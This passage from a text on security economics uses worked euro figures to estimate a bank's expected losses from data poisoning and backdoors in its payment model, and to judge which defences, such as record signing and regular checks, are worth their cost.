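A rate per input suits evasion but not poisoning, because one poisoning attack can cause thousands of wrong decisions, or none until the attacker uses the backdoor months later. Gordon and Loeb's way of counting losses suits poisoning better. If the bank estimates a 10% chance of an attempt each year, a 50% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a loss of €400,000 from a successful attack, its expected loss is €20,000 a year.

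On these figures, defences that reduce accuracy look expensive. Losing one percentage point of accuracy on a million ordinary payments means 10,000 extra mistakes, which cost €100,000 a year. That is five times the expected loss from poisoning, and certified voting defences can reduce accuracy by much more than one point. Signing records doesn't affect accuracy. If it costs €4,000 a year, it breaks even when it prevents a fifth of the expected loss, although it can't stop a fraud ring that poisons the data with its own payments.

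The loss also depends on how quickly the bank notices the attack. If a backdoor costs the bank €40,000 a month and nobody finds it for ten months, the loss is €400,000. Regular checks that find it after three months would reduce the loss to €120,000. If the chance of a successful attack is 5% a year, the checks save an average of €14,000 a year, so the bank should be willing to spend up to that amount on them each year.

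The chance of poisoning is even harder to estimate than p, because an audit of recent payments can't reveal a backdoor that nobody has used yet. The bank can instead work backwards from the price of a control. If a control costs €10,000 a year and would halve the loss from a €400,000 attack, it is worth buying when the yearly chance of a successful attack is above one in twenty. The bank's managers may well be able to agree on whether the chance is higher or lower than that, even if they can't estimate it exactly.
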